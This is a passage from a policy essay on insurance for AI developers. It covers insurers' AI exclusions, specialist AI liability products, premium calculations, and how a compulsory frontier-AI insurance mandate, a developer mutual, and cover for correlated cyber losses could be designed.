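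The evidence that wins a victim's case can also let the insurer refuse to pay. California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully. The state's hacking statute requires Hugging Face to show that somebody at OpenAI acted knowingly, and stronger evidence of that would also strengthen the insurer's grounds for refusal. OpenAI could pay such a claim itself, but a small developer might not be able to, which could leave its victim with an unpaid judgment.

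The code also forbids cover for penalties and restitution when the state sues under the Unfair Competition Law, as it has sued OpenAI. California doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages either. Developers would therefore have to pay Weil's proposed awards for near misses themselves, which strengthens deterrence as long as they have the money.

Existing policies give little protection against a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payment for any single error, often far below the yearly limit. Suppose the hypothetical developer's policy has a yearly limit of $300 million and, for each claim, a limit of $50 million and a deductible of $1 million. If the developer owed $5 billion for the rare attack, the insurer would pay $50 million, or 1%. If the developer owed each of the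 200 ordinary victims $200,000, every claim would fall below the deductible and the insurer would pay nothing, unless the policy let the developer combine them into one claim.

### Silent AI

Many policies don't mention AI. The insurance industry uses the term "silent AI" for cover that a policy neither explicitly grants nor explicitly excludes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. A cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but it is unclear whether tricking a chatbot counts.

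When a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder often benefits, because American courts tend to read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Brokers told Trout that they expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. Insurers may therefore owe money for a risk they never charged for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, finds that insurers have largely not priced the risk from AI agents into existing kinds of insurance.

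Insurers have already faced disputes over property policies that did not clearly address cyber attacks. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under such policies. Its insurers invoked a war exclusion because the malware was widely blamed on Russia, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. By then, Lloyd's had told its insurers to grant or exclude cyber cover explicitly in their property policies. Where policies do not mention AI, insurers can likewise explicitly cover or exclude it, and many have chosen to exclude it.

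### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms like defamation, and the third applies to separate policies on products and completed work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems that create code, so it seems to include an agent that writes its own attack tools.

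These forms have a limited effect on cover for cyber losses, because general liability insurance already did not cover most of a clinic's financial loss. The injured patient is most likely to be worse off, since the hospital and the developer could both be uninsured for the claim.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Read literally, that includes use by a criminal. If attackers used a model to find a flaw in a software company's product and customers sued the company, the insurer could refuse to pay even if the company had never used AI itself.

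Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers in all 50 states had permission to use such exclusions by July 2026.

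Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI do not necessarily do so. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. A co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, predicted to Big I that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms at once, but Testudo gains customers when they do. The number of policies that contain an AI exclusion does not appear to be public.

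The fullest policy response so far is a September 2026 paper from CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, makes four recommendations:

1. NIST, the federal standards agency, should run a database of AI incidents.
2. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, should set up a working group on AI.
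3. The government should introduce a backstop in stages, along the lines of the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents.
4. Licensed independent verifiers should check AI systems.

The database would supply some of the loss figures that regulators and insurers now have to guess. Verifiers could inspect a developer's test environment, which an outside scan cannot do. But Allen's main aim is to help businesses adopt AI by making insurance easier to get. Even if every business that uses AI could insure itself, developers would still pay for very little of the harm under current liability rules.

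### What insurers publicly claim to cover

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of the market. They listed 55 threats, from false chatbot answers to self-spreading AI worms, and 26 insurance items: 14 AI products or additions to policies, six older kinds of policy, and six existing or expected exclusions. Three people separately coded each of the 1,430 pairings of threat and insurance item, using public documents.

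| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Exclusion | 91 | 19.7% |
| None, or too little evidence | 969 | |

The team's figure does not mean that insurers cover about half of AI risk. They describe it as an upper bound, and they counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it, even though the contract might differ. Each combination also counts equally, however little insurance the company sells. The team may have undercounted exclusions too. They counted only three threats as excluded by Verisk's broadest form, because they included only those that the published wording clearly captures, but a court could read the form to exclude many more.

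Insurers are most willing to cover problems such as false answers and copyright infringement, which mainly arise between a business and the people it deals with. No product in the study by Leung and colleagues covers what they call foundation model concentration. Thousands of companies depend on a few AI models, so a failure in one model could cause claims from all the companies that use it at once. They test each risk against six conditions for insurability: losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of each other, limited in size, affordable to insure and not intended by the policyholder. Concentration fails the conditions on independence, size and affordability.

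The same conditions separate the hypothetical developer's two kinds of harm. If its 200 ordinary attacks a year are independent, the yearly number will usually be between about 170 and 230, which an insurer can plan for. The jump in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 suggests they are not fully independent. The rare attack hits thousands of companies at once, so an insurer does not spread that risk by covering many of them.

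### The new specialist insurance

Several companies now sell insurance written for AI. The details below are mainly from Leung and colleagues, with Testudo's conditions from Big I.

| Product | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI Liability | False outputs and other AI failures | Up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC AI Liability | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
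| Testudo AI Liability | Harm from AI that a business buys from a supplier | Not open to AI developers |
| Munich Re aiSure | A seller's guarantee of how well its model performs | Pays under the terms of the guarantee |
| Coalition | AI-related cyber losses, and the cost of responding to deepfakes | Additions to a cyber policy |

Some of these insurers examine the AI system itself. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes using outside evaluations and certificates to set terms and prices. This is the company's account of its own product, but an insurer covering an AI developer would need something closer to this approach than to a questionnaire about passwords.

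None of the published limits would cover much of the loss from a catastrophe. AIUC's $50 million is 1% of what the hypothetical developer would owe for the rare attack. Developers may also have gaps in their cover. Testudo does not insure them because it considers them already covered by tech E&O policies, but Leung and colleagues find that these policies often exclude or underinsure AI that a company built itself. GovAI believes that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates.

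### Prices

Insurers often express a premium as a percentage of the policy limit. Trout gives these rough ranges:

| Type of insurance | Yearly premium as a share of the limit | Cost of a $100 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $50,000–$500,000 |
| Tech E&O | 0.3–3% | $300,000–$3 million |
| Catastrophes caused by frontier AI, if offered | About 6–10% | $6 million–$10 million |

Cyber insurance for very large and complex companies can cost ten times as much as the table shows. The range for frontier AI comes from Trout's conversations with insurers, not from sales, so it is much less certain. Trout expects a few insurers might offer limits of a few hundred million dollars at that price, and hardly any would go much beyond $500 million.

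A premium of 6–10% of the cover looks extremely high next to the hypothetical developer's 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. On $500 million of cover, the premium would be $30 million to $50 million a year, while the expected payout would be $5 million, assuming an attack led the insurer to pay the full amount. One explanation is that insurers do not trust the 1% figure. At 5%, the upper estimate from the second section, the expected payout would be $25 million and the premium would look ordinary.

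The insurer also needs to have $500 million ready, and with so few frontier developers it cannot spread that risk over many similar customers. If its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting the money at risk, that adds $25 million. Adding the $5 million expected payout brings the total to $30 million, the bottom of Trout's range, even if everyone accepts the 1%. Better safety data would reduce the first cost more easily than the second.

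The $500 million of cover is also about the amount at which insurance would start to make this developer more careful. Under strict liability, the $15 million precaution from the previous section saves the developer only $12 million a year in expected payments. It also cuts the insurer's expected payout by $3 million (0.6% of $500 million). If the insurer passed on that whole saving through a lower premium, the developer would break even on the precaution, and with slightly more cover it would gain.

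### What the leading developers have

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged with the broker Aon. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower. Cover of $300 million could pay 6% of a $5 billion liability, though OpenAI may have bought more since then. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models.

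OpenAI had also discussed self-insurance, setting aside investors' money to pay claims. It had raised $60 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Another option was a captive, an insurance company that OpenAI would own. Trout says that Google and Microsoft already have captives, but would not let a developer use one to satisfy an insurance mandate. Both arrangements leave the loss with the developer, so it has just as much reason to be careful, but no outsider with money at stake checks its work.

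When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that a severe AI incident could cause more harm than one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, has the capacity or expertise to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short once, when it did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that the company has made some promises to reimburse others for losses with no upper limit.

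Anthropic could pay a very large claim without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has about $131 billion on hand, so Trout's 2025 judgment that a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt the company is out of date. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so if it failed, its victims would probably have to share its remaining assets with its suppliers.

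## Writing an insurance mandate

No American law requires frontier developers to carry insurance for harm their models cause to others, and no bill in Congress appears to either. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that an amendment would be enough to add compulsory insurance.

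The drafter of such an amendment has to decide which firms must insure, against which harms and up to what limit. The drafter also has to specify which exclusions to forbid, which insurers qualify, who inspects the developer and what happens if nobody will sell the cover. A mistake in one of these provisions can make others ineffective. For example, a $2 billion limit achieves little if developers can buy the policy from their own subsidiaries.

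### What insurance might correct

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to act on safety individually (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says AI Labs Have Enough Incentive to Build Safely*). He would be right in an ideal market, where a developer that could pay all its damages and weighed them correctly would take proper care without insurance. The case for a mandate therefore depends on finding a problem that weakens those incentives and that an insurer could correct.

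Trout calls such things distortions, and his December 2025 paper looks for them in frontier AI. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), could gain from a mandate, though he did the research before joining and the company did not fund it. These are the main distortions he finds:

| Distortion | Effect on developers | What an insurer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to pay | They ignore losses larger than their assets | Charge for those losses in advance |
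| Race for market share | They spend on what wins customers, and preventing rare disasters does not | Set minimum precautions for every policyholder, since it does not care which one wins |
| Safety research that rivals can copy | Each pays the whole cost and gets part of the benefit | Fund research that cuts claims across the industry |
| Shared reputation | One firm's disaster could turn the public against all of them, but each would rather the others paid to prevent it | Inspect all of them |
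| Hope of government rescue | They expect taxpayers to bear part of a disaster | Put private money at risk first |
| Overconfidence and short horizons | Founders and managers neglect losses that will probably not happen in their time | Turn a distant loss into a yearly bill |

Several of these reinforce each other. A start-up that loses money every year may fear falling behind its rivals more than being sued. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most.

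Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main distortion, though he had expected it to be. He considered whether companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most he thought commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. He thought many of the start-ups could not, though Anthropic has since become far richer. He also guessed that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

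That guess is an intuition and proves little by itself. But if Trout is right, a mandate on rich developers is useful mainly because it gives an outsider a reason to inspect them, and only a little because it makes money available to victims. The hypothetical developer, with $2 billion in assets and a possible $5 billion liability, is closer to the start-ups and needs both the inspection and the money for victims.

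### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to fail with one that he expects to work:

| Choice | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Forbidden for the named catastrophes |
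| Insurers | Any, including pure captives | No pure captives, and only insurers with strong finances |

Under the broad mandate, he predicts, several insurers would compete for the new business. They would keep prices low to win customers and learn about the risk by waiting for claims. The largest developers would insure themselves. Under the narrow mandate, one claim could cost the insurer $2 billion, so it would have to study the developers before any claim came in.

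The comparison is a little unfair because Trout puts nearly every weak choice into the same mandate. A legislature could require many firms to carry cover and still ban captives, or set a high limit and still allow some exclusions.

### Which firms must insure

Businesses that use AI can sometimes prevent a loss more cheaply than the developer, which is one reason to include them in the mandate. But including them would produce thousands of small policies, and insurers have little reason to examine each one closely. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

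A narrow mandate has to define who counts as a frontier developer. It could borrow the definition in a model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk. The definition covers AI models that are capable across several domains, powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm, and trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOPs). The bill leaves out start-ups, university researchers and businesses that only use a model.

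Training compute is easy to check before any harm occurs, but it measures a model's size, not how well it can hack. As training methods improve, models below a compute threshold will be able to do what only models above it can do today. A drafter could therefore also require insurance for any developer whose model passes a set of hacking benchmarks. The first serious attack may come from an uninsured developer's model if the threshold is too high, while hundreds of firms that could never cause a catastrophe will have to pay for insurance certificates if it is too low.

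### Which harms the policy must cover

Compulsory insurance is poorly suited to the 200 ordinary attacks a year. Even if the law made the hypothetical developer pay its full $40 million share, the developer could pay from its own assets, and an insurer would only add the cost of handling the claims. Insurance is most useful for the rare attack, which the developer cannot pay for. Trout sets the threshold for a catastrophe at losses of more than $100 million.

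A statute that uses such a threshold has to define what counts as one event. The rare attack spreads through thousands of companies, many of which might lose only a few million dollars each. If the insurer could treat each company's loss as a separate event, every loss might fall below $100 million and the policy would pay nothing.

A mandate also needs a clearer liability rule, because the policy pays only what the developer legally owes. Trout argues that combining the mandate with strict liability would also give insurers more reason to prevent attacks. Under negligence, custom often sets the standard of care, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could limit its claims by keeping the industry's usual precautions modest. It would have little reason to pay for research showing that better precautions were possible. Under strict liability, the insurer would save money whenever an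 attack was prevented.

A mandate needs a separate clause on wilful acts, because the evidence that wins a victim's case may also let the insurer refuse to pay. British law on compulsory motor insurance deals with a similar problem by making the insurer pay the victim in many cases where it could have refused the driver's claim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the driver.

### The limit and its price

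The policy limit determines how much of the loss from a catastrophe the insurer covers. The $15 million precaution reduces the developer's own expected losses by $12 million a year, so the developer's premium must fall by at least $3 million to make the precaution worth buying. The last column is based on the insurer passing all its savings on to the developer.

| Policy limit | Premium at 6–10% of the limit | Expected yearly payout | Developer's total saving from the $15 million precaution |
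|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $6–10 million | $1 million | $12.6 million |
| $500 million | $30–50 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $2 billion | $120–200 million | $20 million | $24 million |

With a $100 million limit, the developer still skips the precaution. It breaks even on the precaution at $500 million, which is also about where insurers may start to refuse coverage. With a $2 billion limit, it gains $9 million a year by taking the precaution. Trout's 6–10% range was for limits of a few hundred million dollars, though, so the price of a $2 billion policy could be higher.

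For $2 billion of cover, the developer would pay six to ten times the insurer's expected payout of $20 million. Most of the difference pays for keeping the $2 billion ready. If investors receive 5% a year, as the previous section assumed, that costs $100 million, and adding the expected payout gives $120 million. An insurer that feared the chance of an attack was 5% would expect to pay out $100 million and would charge about $200 million. The insurer must also cover its expenses, including the engineers who inspect the developer.

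The premium is therefore larger than the harm it is meant to internalise. The rare attack causes $50 million of expected harm a year, and even the lowest premium is more than twice that. The extra money does benefit victims, who would have $4 billion available to them after an attack instead of $2 billion. But a government that only wanted to change the developer's behaviour would find this an expensive way to do it. Trout thinks the major developers can afford the premiums, and the richest surely can. A $200 million premium is about 0.15% of what Anthropic has on hand.

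The drafter also has to set the deductible. If the policy paid from the first dollar, the developer would lose nothing in a $1 billion attack except through later premiums. Under Weil's proposal, the insurance would pay only after the developer had used up its own assets. This keeps everything the developer owns at stake, but it must go bankrupt before the policy pays. A deductible of several hundred million dollars would be a reasonable compromise for a company of this size. The policy's limit should apply to each event separately, and legal defence costs should not count against it. Otherwise, earlier claims and legal fees might leave far less than the full $2 billion of a policy for victims.

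Even then, $1 billion of the $5 billion liability would remain unpaid. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes covering losses above the limit with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

### Which exclusions to forbid

The usual exclusions for war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure matter most, because a large cyber attack could easily involve both. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from cyber policies. If a mandate allowed these exclusions, a developer could satisfy it with a $2 billion policy that would not pay if North Korean hackers attacked a power grid.

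Exclusions do keep insurance available, because an insurer that must cover everything has to allow for disasters it has never thought of and may prefer to sell nothing. It is probably better to forbid exclusions only for named scenarios, such as an attack by the developer's own agents, misuse of a hosted model by a state, or malware that takes down a cloud provider. Insurers could then model each scenario. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price risks fairly well once they have noticed them, but handle overlooked risks badly.

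The government could prepare the list in advance. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the government has made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks for years, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If insurers did this a year before a mandate took effect, they would have something to base their prices on. Lawmakers would also learn which scenarios no insurer was willing to cover.

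### Which insurers qualify

Pure captives are the easiest way to escape a mandate. The developer sets up an insurance subsidiary and pays it a premium of, say, $160 million for a $2 billion policy. The money stays within the group, and if an attack happens, the captive can pay only what its parent has put into it.

Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, are legal and common, and large companies often use them to meet other insurance requirements because they are cheaper to run. A captive that held $2 billion in safe assets, out of its parent's reach, would protect victims as well as any other insurer. So would requiring the developer to set aside that much of its own money. But neither would bring in an outsider to question, for example, a manager who resumed a test after an alarm. That outside scrutiny is the main benefit Trout hopes to gain from making rich developers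 insure. Captives would also favour those developers over rivals too small to insure themselves. If the largest companies comply within weeks without being inspected, the ban on captives is missing or ineffective.

A ban also has to cover indirect arrangements such as fronting, in which an ordinary insurer issues the policy and passes nearly all the risk to the customer's captive. The drafter can prevent this by requiring the insurer to keep a minimum share of each loss.

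Trout would also require insurers to have a financial-strength rating of A or better from the rating agency AM Best. Otherwise, weak insurers could win business by charging too little, since they would have little to lose if a large claim ruined them. A good rating may not be enough for an insurer that covers only a few AI developers. European rules, for example, require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay for an attack with a 0.1% chance of happening each year. The mandate should therefore require a specialised insurer to show that it could pay one full claim, however unlikely it thinks an attack is.

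### Who inspects the developer

Most current bills rely on auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire government-licensed auditors, known as independent verification organisations. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five of them. SB 813, a California bill that failed this year, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private organisation's standards.

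Weil objects that the developer typically chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around for the credit-rating agency that would rate their securities highest, and the agencies competed by being lenient. To catch every lenient auditor, a government would need enough expertise to do the audits itself.

Under Weil's alternative, the insurer carries out the inspection itself or hires the specialists an auditor would have used. It has a reason to judge the risk accurately, because it loses money if its estimate is too low and the customer if it is too high. The government only has to set the minimum cover and check that the insurer is solvent. Weil cites as a precedent Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 and was backed by fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment.

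But developers would choose their insurers too, and an insurer that undercharges for a rare attack may not find out for decades. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a claim. An underwriter who was lenient with developers could win their business, earn ten years of bonuses and leave the loss to a successor. Weil's argument is therefore weaker for the catastrophes that Trout's mandate covers than for losses that happen fairly often. Weil concedes that when a loss is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. For very rare attacks, that requirement may do more good than the premium.

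Insurers also have to reassess a developer as its activities change. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the whole company, with a new assessment whenever it starts a frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds abilities beyond those it had tested. Workers' compensation insurers already do something similar when they adjust premiums at the end of the year to match the employer's actual payroll. The July attack suggests that any hacking test run without the usual safeguards should also trigger a new assessment. The insurer should be able to see safety alerts and how managers responded to them.

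### If nobody will sell the cover

An AI insurance mandate could halt developers' work if it took effect before anyone was selling policies. Something similar happened with terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout notes that major construction projects then came to a halt, because lenders often insisted on the insurance.

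Weil would accept some of this. He argues that the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices. That is persuasive when insurers have assessed several developers and refused the careless one, but much less so when they refuse everybody because they do not understand the risk, since being careful then does not help a developer get insured. Trout considers it a hollow victory to halt all AI development for lack of insurance.

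Waiving the requirement whenever insurers refuse would be worse, because a developer could avoid it by being difficult to inspect. A legislature could instead start with a coverage limit that insurers will sell, perhaps $500 million, and raise it on a fixed timetable. It could also create the supply itself through a joint underwriting association, in which regulators make insurers share a risk that none of them would take alone. If 40 insurers each took $50 million, for example, they could offer a $2 billion policy. Trout expects high premiums and a hostile relationship with the developers, so he would use the association mainly as a threat. He would prefer that the developers insure each other.

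### A mutual owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes one for frontier AI. (Rune Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC.) The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool their safety research. The paper argues that ordinary lawsuits do little of this, because most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigating what went wrong. GovAI also lists a developer mutual among possible ways to cover AI catastrophes.

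In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire mutual in Philadelphia, where one careless household could burn down a street. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe how the mutual encouraged brick construction and spread fire-prevention practices. Frontier developers are in a similar position because a disaster at one could bring a public backlash against all of them. They also know more about the technology than any insurer, and Trout suggests that they could lend their engineers to a mutual of their own.

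A mutual might be much cheaper than separate policies. Suppose five developers like the hypothetical one each need $2 billion of cover. If they are unlikely to have claims in the same year, a single $2 billion fund can back all five policies, with each member putting in $400 million. If that money also costs 5% a year, each member pays $20 million for it and $20 million for expected claims. That total of $40 million compares with at least $120 million for a separate policy. An ordinary insurer that covered all five could share its capital in the same way, but a mutual would also return any surplus to its members.

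The members would have to provide the $2 billion at the start. If they paid only the $20 million each for expected claims, the fund would take 20 years to build up, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of them would cause the rare attack in that time. The fund would also fall short if two members faced claims at the same time, perhaps because hackers had found the same way past both companies' safeguards.

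Sharing claims gives members a strong reason to watch each other. If one caused a $2 billion claim, the other four would pay $1.6 billion of it. They could vote to require better isolation of dangerous tests, and a member that refused could face higher premiums or lose its cover. Under a mandate, a member without cover would have to stop work, so the members would have real power over each other.

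Trout proposes that the government first endorse the mutual, then turn to a joint underwriting association if the developers fail to organise one. Developers probably would not organise a mutual without a mandate, because each would have to put up money and reveal its mistakes to its rivals in exchange for cover it is free to go without today.

### Premiums that ignore a developer's own care

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price AI risk in a way that rewards safer developers. If the premium depended only on a company's size, the hypothetical developer would not take the $15 million precaution, because doing so would not lower its premium.

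Trout replies that an insurer can require a precaution without knowing exactly how to price it, as cyber insurers already do. In the example, the $15 million precaution would cut the insurer's expected payout by $12 million a year and cost the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have a strong reason to require it. Under a mandate, the developer could not avoid the requirement by going uninsured.

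The same power could lead an insurer to demand too much precaution. Moving from the $15 million precaution to the $30 million one would save the insurer another $4 million a year. But it would cost the developer $15 million more and prevent only $10 million of harm, so society would be worse off. Competition between insurers would limit such demands, but there may be only one insurer. A mutual is less likely to make this mistake because its members pay for the precautions as well as the claims.

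Trout also argues that crude premiums still discourage risky activity. A developer that pays more when it trains more models or serves more users will do somewhat less of both, though this doesn't make each test safer. The reduction matters if the race for market share is pushing developers to release models too quickly.

### Small entrants

A $2 billion policy would cost a new company at least as much as an established one. For the small research group with $10 million in assets described earlier, the cheapest premium would be 12 times everything it owned. The mandate would in effect ban the group from publishing a frontier model, while similar models from abroad remained free to download.

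Weil's answer would be enough if premiums matched expected harm, because a company that could not pay for the harm it caused should not be doing the work. But insurers would charge well above expected harm. Suppose a new developer's work is worth $100 million a year and causes $50 million of expected harm. Society gains $50 million a year from the work, but a $120 million annual premium would shut the developer down.

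Trout suggests that the required limit could rise with a developer's activity. With a $200 million limit, the newcomer would pay $12–20 million and could stay in business. But a small company's model can do as much damage as a large one's. If it caused the $5 billion liability, the policy would cover 4% of it. A mutual open to newcomers might work better, since each would pay a fair share for the full cover and would not have to find an insurer willing to risk $2 billion.

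### Collusion within a mutual

A mutual would bring together a handful of competing companies. They could use it to learn each other's plans, agree on a slower pace of releases or keep a rival out. Some safety advocates might welcome a slower pace, but customers would have no say in it.

Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from boycott claims, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. The act protects only the business of insurance, and a court might decide that an agreement about when to release models is not part of that business. The statute creating the mandate should specify which safety agreements are lawful and guarantee membership to any developer that meets published standards.

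Trout also says that a mutual would be independent enough to check its members, since no single member would control the board. But the members together would control it, and all of them would benefit from low premiums and easy inspections as long as no disaster happened. Independent directors, published assessments and a regulator with the right to see the mutual's records would reduce the danger of lax oversight. A joint underwriting association avoids that danger because its owners are insurers, who want higher premiums. This may be a reason to take such an association more seriously than Trout does.

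### Displacing public regulation

If insurers inspect developers, legislators may decide that the government doesn't need to, and the public would depend on insurers that care only about losses they must pay for. Under a mandate with a $2 billion limit, an insurer has no reason to distinguish between a $5 billion disaster and a $500 billion one. Trout accepts that this concern is justified, and Weil would keep public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect.

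Private and public rules can also support each other. Car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. According to Allen, state and local governments almost always adopt model building codes, partly because insurers grade each community on how strictly it enforces them. An insurer's rule on isolating hacking tests could become law in the same way.

Insurers also lobby in their own interest, and could push to keep developers' liability small. Trout cites a mildly reassuring study, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers drove the American laws restricting injury lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s. To guard against such lobbying, the mandate should say that a policy never excuses a developer from a safety rule or a lawsuit. It should also require insurers to give the government their incident reports and inspection results, so that public officials learn about the technology too.

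## Paying for losses too large for private insurers

Even with a $2 billion policy, the hypothetical developer would still owe $3 billion of its $5 billion liability after the rare attack. Because the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, this top layer has an expected cost of $30 million a year. If nobody else covers it, the developer pays until its $2 billion in assets runs out, and victims lose the last $1 billion. The developer bears $20 million of the expected cost and victims bear $10 million. Other developers, the government or investors could cover this layer, but some of these arrangements would leave the developer with almost none of the cost.

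### Why cyber losses do not average out

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. It expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims is nearly always between 70 and 130. If one flaw hits either all 10,000 companies or none, the expected cost is still $100 million, but about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion.

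Even a weak link between losses makes a big difference. Let σ be the standard deviation of one company's yearly loss (a measure of how much it varies), n the number of companies and ρ the correlation between any two companies' losses. The standard deviation of the average loss per company is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the example, σ is about $100,000 and the expected loss per company is $10,000. When ρ is zero, the average loss varies by only about $1,000. When ρ is 0.01, it varies by about $10,000, as much as the expected loss, and adding more companies barely reduces that variation.

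Cyber losses are correlated because companies use the same technology. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers, and three companies lead the market for cloud infrastructure, according to the *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), which the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies submitted to the US Treasury. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, face the same problem. AI adds another shared dependency, since over 80% of deployments rely on three model providers, according to GovAI. AI could also help attackers exploit a shared flaw at thousands of organisations before those organisations can fix it.

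American insurers have promised far more cyber cover than they could pay at once. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the total limits of the cyber policies reported to the Treasury at $1.9 trillion. Premiums were about $9 billion in 2024. Claims equal to 1% of those limits would total $19 billion, about two years of premiums.

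Private insurers have coped with cyber losses so far. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. By one estimate, the loss was $1.5 billion, about a tenth of that year's global cyber premiums. The Federal Insurance Office describes the event as a near miss. How much worse an event could be is unknown. Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses* reports that estimates cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, range from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion for one severe incident.

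### War, infrastructure and unnamed attackers

Insurers exclude some of the largest correlated losses. Since 31 March 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country's security or ability to function, according to Browne Jacobson's *State backed cyber attacks*. The most widely used wording still covers some state-backed attacks outside a war, S&P Global reports. If North Korea stole one company's records, a policy with that wording would probably pay, but it might not if North Korea shut down a national payment system.

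Policies also commonly exclude failures of infrastructure such as electricity and telecoms, because one outage can affect every customer in a region. The broker Aon told the Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or tightly limit both kinds of event.

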